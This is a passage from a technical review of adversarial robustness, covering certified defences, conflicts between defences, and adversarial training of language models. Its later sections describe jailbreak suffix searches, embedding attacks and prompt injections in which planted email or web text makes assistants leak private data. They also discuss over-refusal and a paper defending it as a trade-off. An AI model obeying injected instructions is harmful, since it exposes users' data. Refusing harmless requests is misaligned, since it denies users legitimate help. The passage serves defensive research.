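For the students, the proof and the attack give close lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. At 8/255, the true value must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%. Training a network that a verifier can handle lowers its accuracy, however. At 8/255, the student has 20 points less clean accuracy than its teacher and 5 points less under AutoAttack. At 2/255, the differences are 9 and 4 points.

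The gap to the best attack-tested networks is much wider. RobustBench's top CIFAR-10 entry has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy for SortNet. Part of this gap comes from the entry's larger network and its hundreds of millions of generated training images. On ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues cite a network with 57.70% accuracy under attack at 4/255. Their best certified result is 13.30%, on shrunken images and at only 1/255.

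### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks because it does not need bounds on their layers. Cohen and colleagues introduced the Gaussian version in 2019. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the base network chooses most often. If the base network chooses that class with probability at least p, and p is above ½, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

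R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The proof considers the worst base network that is compatible with p. Its boundary is flat and lies at a distance R from the image. If an attacker moves the image by R towards that boundary, exactly half of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side. For any other base network with the same p, the majority lasts at least as far.

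With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.32 for p = 0.9 and 0.58 for p = 0.99. The true p is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit by sampling, and the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 512 noisy copies receive the same label, p is at least 0.987 with 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.55.

Salman and colleagues (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their attack targets the smoothed classifier by averaging the base network's predicted probabilities over several noisy copies of an image and changing the image to raise the loss of that average. The base network then trains on noisy copies of the attacked image. This teaches it to predict the same class for a clear majority of noisy copies, which raises p and therefore R. They reported higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet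 than with training on noise alone. The attack is not used to compute the final certificate, so a weak attack could make the training less effective but could not inflate the certified accuracy.

Ensembles can also raise p. *CEAR* (2026) combines several smoothed classifiers. On a dataset harder than MNIST, with σ = 0.25, it certified 51% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 46% for an earlier ensemble method and 37% for ordinary smoothing.

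*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, with 85.4% clean accuracy. Because CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, that radius also covers every max-norm change of up to about 3.5/255. The paper also reports certifying 32.7% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5 and 8.52% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Under the formula above, the CIFAR-10 result at radius 2.0 would require fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁵ to get a different label, which nobody could establish by sampling. The method must therefore rely on a different certificate, so its results are not directly comparable with those of ordinary smoothing.

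Smoothing needs hundreds or thousands of network evaluations for each prediction. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proposes a faster method. On ImageNet, only diffusion-based methods beat it, and they took 9 to 12 times as long.

### Certified detection

A classifier can also reject a suspicious input instead of labeling it. In the linear example, a Euclidean change of up to 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.1 × √5, or about 0.224. An attack of up to that size can flip the label only by moving the score across zero, so the final score is within 0.224 of zero. Rejecting every input with a score in that range catches all such attacks, but it also rejects any unaltered inputs with scores in the same range.

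Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, extend this argument to networks with many classes. (They are not the team behind TRADES.) Let q be the lead of the highest score over the second highest. If the network is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, an alteration of length at most ε that changes the prediction from x to x′ satisfies

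q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε − q(x)

The detector has no access to the original x, but q(x) cannot be negative, so the detector can reject every input whose lead is at most √2 · L · ε.

On SortNet, where L is known, this detector caught every attack at ε = 0.5 and rejected 58.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A baseline that rejects inputs whose certified radius is below ε rejected 86.0% of those images. The certified radius is q/(√2 · L), so the two rules are identical for the same network and the same L. The difference probably comes from a looser constant in the baseline, not from the new theorem. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues state that the fully certified detector rejects 35–41% of unaltered images at this budget, but those figures belong to two other detectors, which only estimate L.

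No useful value of L is known for ordinary networks, so these two detectors estimate it for each input. The first compares the input with an attacked copy of it. The second also uses a nearby point with a larger lead, called the local centroid. A rejection counts as certified if the estimate is large enough for the theorem to apply. On an ordinary VGG16 network at ε = 0.1, about 75% of successful attacks met this condition.

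This share is a weaker guarantee than the word "certified" suggests. Checking the condition requires the original image, so an operator cannot tell which rejections are certified. The share also fell to about 9% under an attack designed against the detectors, although they still rejected every altered image. Estimating L from more points raised it to 98.0% for the first detector and 77.5% for the second.

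Zhang and colleagues claim that any training method which enlarges margins will directly tighten their certified detection. They tested this by adversarially training the VGG16 with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. The arrows in the table go from ordinary to adversarial training, and the attacks use PGD.

| Detector and budget | Unaltered images rejected | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked copy, 0.05 | 15.3% → 4.0% | 100% → 92.0% |
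| Attacked copy, 0.5 | 92.7% → 29.8% | 100% → 98.4% |
| Local centroid, 0.05 | 15.6% → 4.0% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Local centroid, 0.5 | 93.6% → 32.2% | 100% → 99.6% |

Adversarial training made the detectors far more usable because they rejected many fewer unaltered images. But Zhang and colleagues do not report the certified share for the adversarially trained network, so these results do not show that the training tightened the guarantee. The detectors also missed some attacks that succeeded against this network, up to 8% in one case. Fewer attacks probably succeed against it, so the total number that get through may still be lower. Testing whether adversarial training tightens the guarantee would require the certified share before and after training, under the attack designed against the detectors.

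## Protecting one model against several threats at once

Every robust accuracy given so far was measured against an attacker with one budget in one norm. The owner of a deployed model may also worry about other kinds of input alteration, people copying the model, and leaks of its training data. Adversarial training against one kind of alteration gives limited protection against others, and it interferes with some of the defences against copying and data leaks.

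### Alterations in more than one norm

Besides the max norm and the Euclidean norm, researchers often use the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker turn 12 colour values from darkest to brightest and leave the rest unchanged.

The three norms allow very different alterations. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one colour value by 0.5, almost 17 times as much as a max-norm budget of 0.03 allows. But the max-norm budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03, a Euclidean distance of 1.66, so neither budget covers every alteration the other allows. The table shows the largest budget in each norm that is guaranteed to be safe for a network that withstands every alteration in the first column, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

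| Robust within | Max norm | Euclidean norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Euclidean norm, 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 norm, 12 | 0.004 | 0.217 | 12 |

Trained networks can do better than these minimums. Mickisch and colleagues, for example, found that max-norm training nearly doubled the average Euclidean margin on handwritten digits. But increasing robustness in one norm can also reduce it in another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, using a data model with one reliable feature and many weak ones, much like that of Tsipras and colleagues.

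With the settings used earlier, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature keeps 95% accuracy under a max-norm attack with a budget of 0.108. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the reliable feature but can hardly change the average of the weak features, so a classifier that uses only that average keeps about 99.8% accuracy.

No classifier can withstand both attackers. Suppose the max-norm attack reverses the weak features of every example labelled +1, and the ℓ1 attack flips the reliable feature of every example labelled −1. In both groups, the reliable feature is now +1 in 95% of examples and the weak features average −η. The two groups have the same distribution, so any classifier gets at least half of the examples wrong. Real images need not behave like this model, but Tramèr and Boneh found a similar conflict in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. No network they trained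 against several kinds of attack was as robust to each kind as a network trained against that kind alone.

They trained these networks in two ways. Both run a separate attack for each norm. One then trains on whichever altered image has the highest loss, and the other trains on all of them and averages the losses. The two-class linear model with w = (2, −1) and x = (0.5, 0.2) shows the difference:

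| Attack | Worst score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm, 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.598 |
| Euclidean norm, 0.3 | 0.129 | 0.631 |
| ℓ1 norm, 0.5 | −0.200 | 0.798 |

The average loss is 0.676, below the 0.693 at which the label flips, even though the ℓ1 attack succeeds. Averaging can therefore hide a weakness in one norm. Training on the worst case would use only the ℓ1 attack until one of the other two caused a higher loss.

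In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter merged the attacks for different norms into one. At each step of PGD, their method computes the best update under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so a single search can switch between norms. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in the max norm, 0.5 in the Euclidean norm and 12 in the ℓ1 norm, they reported 47.0% accuracy against all three kinds of attack, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack on it, so this accuracy cannot exceed the network's accuracy against attacks in the norm where it is weakest.

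### Proving who owns a model

The owner of a model may want evidence that someone has copied it or used its training data. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) trained more than 1,000 networks to test whether three ways of obtaining such evidence still work alongside adversarial training.

- With a backdoor watermark, the network memorises 100 images from an unrelated dataset, each with an arbitrary label. For CIFAR-10 these were traffic signs. The owner later shows them to a suspect model. A ten-class model that guessed at random would match 97 or more of the 100 labels with a probability of about 10⁻⁹².
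- Radioactive data marks the dataset instead. The owner makes imperceptible changes to 10% of the training images, and a network trained on them then has a lower loss on the marked versions than on the originals.
- Dataset inference requires no change to the training. It measures how far images lie from a suspect model's decision boundary and tests whether the owner's training images stand out in the way they do for the original model.

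Szyller and Asokan counted a combination as a conflict if it lowered clean or robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points or watermark accuracy by more than 30. They also counted it as a conflict if the radioactive signal fell below 0.01 or the p-value of dataset inference rose above 0.001. They repeated each combination ten times. The arrows in the table show the effect of combining the methods compared with using each one alone.

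| Dataset | Watermark accuracy | Robust accuracy with watermark | Radioactive signal | Robust accuracy with radioactive data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% → 99% | 95% → 88% | 0.284 → 0.001 | 95% → 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99% → 99% | 69% → 51% | 0.191 → 0.000 | 69% → 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97% → 97% | 82% → 65% | 0.202 → 0.003 | 82% → 81% |

Adversarial training eliminated the radioactive signal. The marks that carry this signal resemble adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training replaces every training image with an attacked version, so the network learns to ignore small changes of this kind.

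Backdoor watermarks behaved differently. Szyller and Asokan had suspected that adversarial training would stop the network from memorising these atypical images, but the network memorised them as well as before and became less robust. They conjecture that the watermark images end up close to ordinary training images inside the network, even though the two sets look nothing alike. The watermarks' arbitrary labels would then create regions where the network predicts wrongly and which an attack can reach. They did not measure margins, which would have tested this explanation directly.

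The size of the loss on CIFAR-10 is uncertain because Szyller and Asokan's PGD attack was probably too weak. They measured 82% robust accuracy for a ResNet-20, a small network, at a max-norm budget of 10/255. The best RobustBench entry reaches only 73.71%, with a far larger network and a smaller budget of 8/255. The drop from 82% to 65% may therefore not match the drop in true robust accuracy.

The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the statistical test could not confirm that clean accuracy had stayed within the 10-point limit. It could confirm this for an 11-point limit, so Szyller and Asokan concluded that clean accuracy was not a source of conflict.

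Changing the settings did not solve the problem. Training with a perturbation budget of 0.1 instead of 0.25 removed the watermark conflict on Fashion-MNIST, but the protection was weaker. A smaller budget did not remove the conflict on CIFAR-10. Using 25 watermark images instead of 100 improved robust accuracy, but the conflict remained on both datasets. Using fewer images also raised the probability of a chance match on CIFAR-10 from 10⁻⁹² to 10⁻¹⁸, though that is still far stronger evidence than anyone would need in an ownership dispute. Marking 20% or 35% of the images as radioactive left the signal near zero and lowered clean accuracy.

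Szyller and Asokan also tried using adversarial training only on the ordinary images and training on the watermark without it. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 65% to 69%, still 13 points below adversarial training alone, and lowered watermark accuracy to 90%. The same separation did not help radioactive data, whose signal rose only from 0.003 to 0.004.

Only dataset inference had no conflict with adversarial training. Its p-values were below 10⁻³⁰ on all three datasets. However, it can wrongly identify an independently trained model as a copy. Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common and trained a separate model on each. The test identified the second model as a copy of the first, with a p-value of 10⁻¹². Dataset inference is therefore poor evidence of copying when someone else could have collected similar data.

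### A rule for predicting conflicts

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation, so *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a rule called Def\Con that predicts conflicts without training anything. It checks whether a later defence might remove something an earlier one relies on or override the earlier one's changes.

1. Check whether both defences act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training.
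2. If they do, predict a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or the whole dataset. Otherwise predict that they are compatible.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness of the model. A backdoor watermark does, because it relies on the model's ability to learn a backdoor.
4. If it does, predict a conflict when the later defence reduces that weakness, deliberately or as a side effect. Otherwise predict that they are compatible.

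Duddu and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible exactly when they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of a rule's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs.

| Test | Def\Con | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 combinations from earlier work | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new combinations, standard settings | 81% | 36% |
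| 30 new combinations, after tuning | 86% | 36% |

The simple rule is a weak baseline, since always answering "compatible" would score 50%. It found none of the conflicts in either test.

Def\Con's designers refined the rule using earlier work, so the 90% figure does not come from an independent test. Six of the eight combinations came from Szyller and Asokan. For backdoor watermarks with adversarial training, the rule correctly predicts a conflict, but it does so because it expects adversarial training to make the watermark ineffective. In Szyller and Asokan's measurements, the watermark survived and robust accuracy fell. Def\Con considers only whether the later defence harms the earlier one, so it cannot predict harm in the other direction.

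The 30 new combinations are a better test. With standard settings, Def\Con classified 27 correctly, including all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts. Tuning then removed one of the conflicts it had missed, which raised its score to 86% even though its predictions hadn't changed. The five conflicts it found are all of one fairly obvious kind: a method for removing backdoors also removes a watermark that is itself a backdoor. There is little evidence yet that the rule can predict less obvious conflicts.

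One of the conflicts it missed involves adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy when Duddu and colleagues added other defences to networks trained with TRADES. They measured it with several versions of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and the network classifies each person as under 30 or not.

| Added to adversarial training | Robust accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | Robust accuracy, UTKFace |
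|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 37.4% |
| Explanations of predictions | 79.0% | 39.3% |
| Watermark in the model's answers | 80.4% | 42.0% |
| Both of these | 79.4% | 39.2% |
| Pruning to remove backdoors | 46.0% | 0.0% |

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to store a backdoor. In adversarially trained networks, it also removed much of the robustness, and no setting that Duddu and colleagues tried prevented this. They suggest that the same weights may store both the backdoor and the robustness. Clean accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.4% on Fashion-MNIST and from 73.4% to 80.3% on UTKFace, which brought both networks within one percentage point of ordinary ones. Pruning thus seemed to undo much of the adversarial training.

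Def\Con predicted no conflict because adversarial training does not rely on a weakness of the model, and the rule checks for overridden changes only when both defences act at the same stage. Extending that check to defences that act at different stages would have caught this conflict, but it would also have wrongly rejected four compatible pairs among the 30, such as a backdoor watermark followed by training for fairness between groups.

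The other additions in the table left robustness intact because, unlike pruning, they do not change the network's weights. The watermark in the model's answers, for instance, changes 0.2% of the predictions that a would-be copier receives, and a copy trained on them learns the changes. An owner who wants both robustness and proof of copying can therefore use this watermark. The apparent gains in robust accuracy mean little, because the figure rose by about two points on each dataset even when the addition was producing an explanation, which does not alter the network. Differences of that size must therefore come from variation between experiments.

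### Privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens each example's gradient if it exceeds a set length and adds random noise. Szyller and Asokan found that DP-SGD destroys backdoor watermarks by suppressing atypical examples, as they had expected adversarial training to do. On CIFAR-10, DP-SGD reduced watermark accuracy from 97% to 12%, barely above chance.

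DP-SGD also seems to conflict with adversarial training. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of the side effects that defences have on other risks, reports that DP-SGD tends to leave training examples closer to the decision boundary and the loss surface less smooth. DP-SGD can also make a network look robust through gradient masking, although some work has found real robustness with suitable settings. Other researchers have changed the training objective so that one network can be both private and robust, but this means redesigning the two methods instead of simply using them together.

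Adversarial training can make a privacy attack called membership inference easier. The attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that someone was a patient at a clinic. The attack exploits differences in how a model treats training records and new ones. Duddu and colleagues explain that adversarial training widens these differences because the network memorises how to resist attacks on its training images.

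An attacker could use the difference in a network's robustness on training and test images to infer which images it was trained on. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues resisted PGD on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of test images. Suppose someone with access to the weights attacks each image with PGD and guesses "training image" whenever the network resists. They would be right about 93% of the time for training images and 56% for new ones, or 74.5% on an equal mix. If they instead guessed "training image" whenever the network labeled the unaltered image correctly, they would be right only 58% of the time. More training data should reduce the risk, since it reduces overfitting.

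### Compression

Engineers often shrink a network to save memory and computation, for example by deleting whole neurons or replacing its weight matrices with simpler ones. Both methods work best when most of the weights' total magnitude is concentrated in a few neurons or a few directions. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that this concentration also makes a network easier to attack.

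Two layers can have weights of the same total size, measured by the sum of their squares, but differ in how strongly they respond to an attack. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 1 in each of four perpendicular directions, while the second multiplies it by 2 in one direction and by 0 in the other three. The zeros make the second layer much easier to compress. But an attacker who changes the input along the one remaining direction changes that layer's output twice as much as any input change of the same length would change the first layer's output.

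Barsbey and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much an attack can raise a network's loss. The bound grows as the network's weights become more concentrated. In a small network with two hidden layers, it correlated at 0.947 with the measured gap between the loss under attack and the loss on unaltered inputs, although an upper bound can be far from the true value. Concentrated weights also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which fool a network on many different images. Larger weights alone lowered ordinary robustness but did not increase this vulnerability.

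Adversarial training raised robustness overall but did not remove the disadvantage of concentrated weights. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one of them with a penalty that concentrated its weights, then pruned both by deleting filters. The network with concentrated weights lost less accuracy as they deleted more filters, but it never matched the clean or robust accuracy the other had before pruning. Choosing how much to prune from each layer separately, and keeping the largest filters similar in size during training, improved both kinds of accuracy after pruning. Barsbey and colleagues recommend combining moderate pruning with other ways of saving computation, such as storing weights at lower precision or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

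## Adversarial training in language models and deployed assistants

An adversarial example for a language model is text that makes the model do something its developer trained it not to do. In a jailbreak, the user writes the text, usually to get an answer to a harmful request. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and an assistant that reads it for the user follows them. Developers train models against both and usually add other safeguards, but they rarely publish results that separate the effect of the training from that of the safeguards.

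### Searching over text

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but can only add or replace whole tokens (words or pieces of words). A threat model for text therefore states which tokens the attacker may add or replace. A common threat model lets the attacker append a fixed number of tokens to a harmful request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and PGD cannot take small steps between them.

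The min-max objective still applies, but the inner maximisation takes far more computation. R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues, searches over tokens by using gradients to suggest replacements and then running the model on hundreds of candidates. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for each such attack. Their own method needs 20 because it alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

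Because a language model has no short list of class scores, the closest equivalent to a classifier's decision boundary for jailbreaks is the line between prompts the model refuses and prompts it complies with. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) calls this line a local safety boundary. Adversarial training is meant to move it further from harmful requests, so that the model still refuses them when they are reworded. If the line moves too far, the model also refuses harmless requests, and this over-refusal is the counterpart of lost clean accuracy.

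For prompt injection, the decision boundary separates the user's instructions from instructions in the retrieved data. A model cannot distinguish them by wording alone, because "forward this email" is legitimate when the user asks for it and an attack when a web page contains it.

### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each adversarial example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ.

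1. Add a small vector to the embedding of every token in x. Take ten gradient steps that make ŷ more likely, keeping each vector within a Euclidean length ε. Call the result x + δ.
2. Compute a loss that falls when the refusal becomes more likely on x + δ and when the harmful answer becomes less likely.
3. Add the ordinary training loss on an unaltered, harmless conversation x_u with a good answer y_u.
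4. Change the weights to lower the total.

With the weights that Xhonneux and colleagues used, the total loss is

−½ log p(y | x + δ) + ½ log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u)

The last term keeps the model helpful on ordinary requests. Without it, the model could lower the loss by refusing everything, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Even with seven harmless training examples for each harmful one, the middle term tended to dominate the loss, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Some models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues limited how far the middle term could lower the loss.

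Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one, whose probabilities are p₀:

h = log[p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². At β = 0.25, it is zero when h = 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is then e², or about 7.4, times what it is in the original model without an attack. Increasing h further raises the loss again, so training does not reward ever stronger refusals.

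The table shows results for three small models. "Suffix" is a search over appended tokens, and "rewriting" uses another language model to rephrase the request repeatedly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and training | Suffix success | Rewriting success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 69.4% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 67.3% | 65% |
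| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 54.3% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 56.7% | 99% |
| Zephyr with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 42.5% |

An altered embedding usually matches no real token, so nobody could type the attacks used in training. The training still protected all three models against suffixes that an attacker could type, but it protected them much less consistently against rewritten requests. Each attack covered only 40 harmful requests, so one request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

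The attack inside the training loop was essential. On a fourth model, Gemma, CAPO lowered the success rate of suffix attacks from 70% to 17.5%, while the same training without altered embeddings lowered it by only 2.5 points. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under suffix attacks, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. When they removed the limit on δ, the embedding attack broke every model. This training therefore does not protect a model with public weights from someone who can edit its embeddings.

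### Training on altered activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attack the model's internal activations instead of its input. If f turns a prompt x into activations and g turns the activations into an answer, the attacker changes f(x) to f(x) + δ. PGD chooses δ to make a specific harmful answer more likely, and the model then learns to refuse despite the change. The attack alters four layers spread through the network, with a separate limit on the Euclidean size of the change at each layer, and only at the positions of the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues expected this to work better than altering inputs because activations represent more abstract features of the text.

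To preserve helpfulness, they either mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised the KL divergence between the original and the trained model's predictions on such conversations. The penalty generally worked better, and they used it for Llama-3-8B. The next table compares the original model, refusal training without an attacker, and refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations.

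| Test | Original | Refusal training | With both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer started by the attacker | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The first four rows give the share of harmful requests that the model answered. Adding the attacks to refusal training lowered this share in every test where refusal training alone had left it above zero. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and took nine times as much computation. The true shares may be lower, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers their automatic grader marked as harmful were not. However, they still found jailbreaks by hand.

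The two kinds of attack may be complementary. On Llama-2-7B, training on both gave better average robustness than training on altered embeddings alone. But the comparison did not include training on altered activations alone, so the activation attacks might account for all of the protection.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Common tests of general ability can miss over-refusal. Researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model scored well this way but refused many harmless requests once they added the template. It had learned to refuse requests based on their style, so it refused "Tell me a story" but answered a politely worded version. It also complied with 12.5% of harmful requests when they were worded politely, although no suffix attack had succeeded.

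They conclude that their own methods cause far fewer refusals. The results on harmless requests in the earlier table support this for Zephyr, where the model trained with CAT answered 99% and the one trained with R2D2 answered 42.5%. The evidence from MMLU is weaker. With the template on, the Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 questions, compared with 308 for R2D2 and none for the original model. Phi-3-Mini also answered a third fewer harmless requests after CAT, even though CAT includes a term meant to prevent this.

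Other losses appear only in conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores conversational answers out of 10, Zephyr fell from 7.28 to 5.51 after CAT, a much larger relative drop than on MMLU. Refusal counts are also imprecise. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals by matching keywords, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, which can misclassify an evasive answer as helpful.

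*CHASE* (2026) trains a model against attacks found by reinforcement learning, and the model then refuses many harmless requests that involve fiction, games or role-play. *CHASE* defends some over-refusal as a reasonable trade-off, citing a finding that 98% of real jailbreaks use some form of pretence. However, this figure does not show what share of requests involving pretence are jailbreaks. If one in a hundred is, a model that refuses them all rejects 99 harmless requests for every attack it stops.

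### Gemini and hidden instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account by a developer of adversarial training in a deployed model. In its scenario, an attacker plants text in an email or calendar invitation to make Gemini send the user's private data elsewhere. To build the training data, the team wrote varied conversations, used automated attacks to find thousands of injections that worked, and paired each with an answer that carried out the user's request and ignored the injection. They then trained Gemini with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

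The table gives Google DeepMind's own figures for the share of test conversations in which the best injection extracted a passport number. The three attacks search for injections in different ways, and all adapt to the model under test. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0, no defence | Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Email, tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
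| Email, attacker trained by feedback | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random-token search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, attacker trained by feedback | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random-token search | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success fell by an average of 47 percentage points, but the strongest attack on the calendar tool still almost always worked. A set of injections designed against Gemini 2.0 made the improvement look much larger, succeeding 92% of the time on that model and only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the improvement if they had tested only these older attacks. Adaptive attacks exposed the same error in work on image classifiers.

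They also tested the training in combination with a warning, placed after the retrieved data, that tells the model not to reveal private information. These are the success rates of the tree search on the calendar tool:

| Model | No warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no adversarial training | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination has the lowest rate, but the warning accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The experiment does not show that adversarial training caused the remaining drop from 10.8% to 6.2%, because the two rows come from different models. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable, which could make it better at obeying the warning or, as Shi and colleagues suggest, easier to attack. A fair test would compare Gemini 2.5 trained with and without the adversarial data. The warning can also stop the assistant from sharing information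 when the user wants it to.

Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training did not noticeably harm Gemini's general ability, and they present this as a counterexample to the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described. They cite Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That score shows that an adversarially trained model can be competitive, but not how Gemini 2.5 would have scored without the training.

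### Browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages and acts on them for its user, so any page can contain an attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. The model tries each attack in a simulator and revises it based on how the agent responds. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that work and strengthens its monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI doesn't report attack success rates or compare the training with the other safeguards, so readers can't tell how much either contributes.

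Anthropic has published more figures from its own tests of its browser agent. In August 2025, it reported that safeguards such as instructions to the model and blocked websites lowered the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. It later compared three newer models against an attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train its models to ignore prompt injections in simulated web pages, and the main added safeguard is a set of classifiers that scan incoming content.

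| Model | Model alone | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards stopped 80 to 86% of the attacks that worked on each model alone, including the most robust model. This is good evidence that the safeguards add protection to an adversarially trained model. It does not show how much the adversarial training itself adds, because Anthropic tested only models that already had it.

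Later results vary widely with the test. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 report on Opus 4.8 says that attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first figure is much higher than the one for Opus 4.5, but the tests differ, so it does not show that Opus 4.8 is weaker. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. With a sample of that size, the same attacks might still work in up to about 2% of such scenarios.

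Attackers succeed much more often when they can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Safeguards can also help much less against repeated attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

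### The variety of attacks in training

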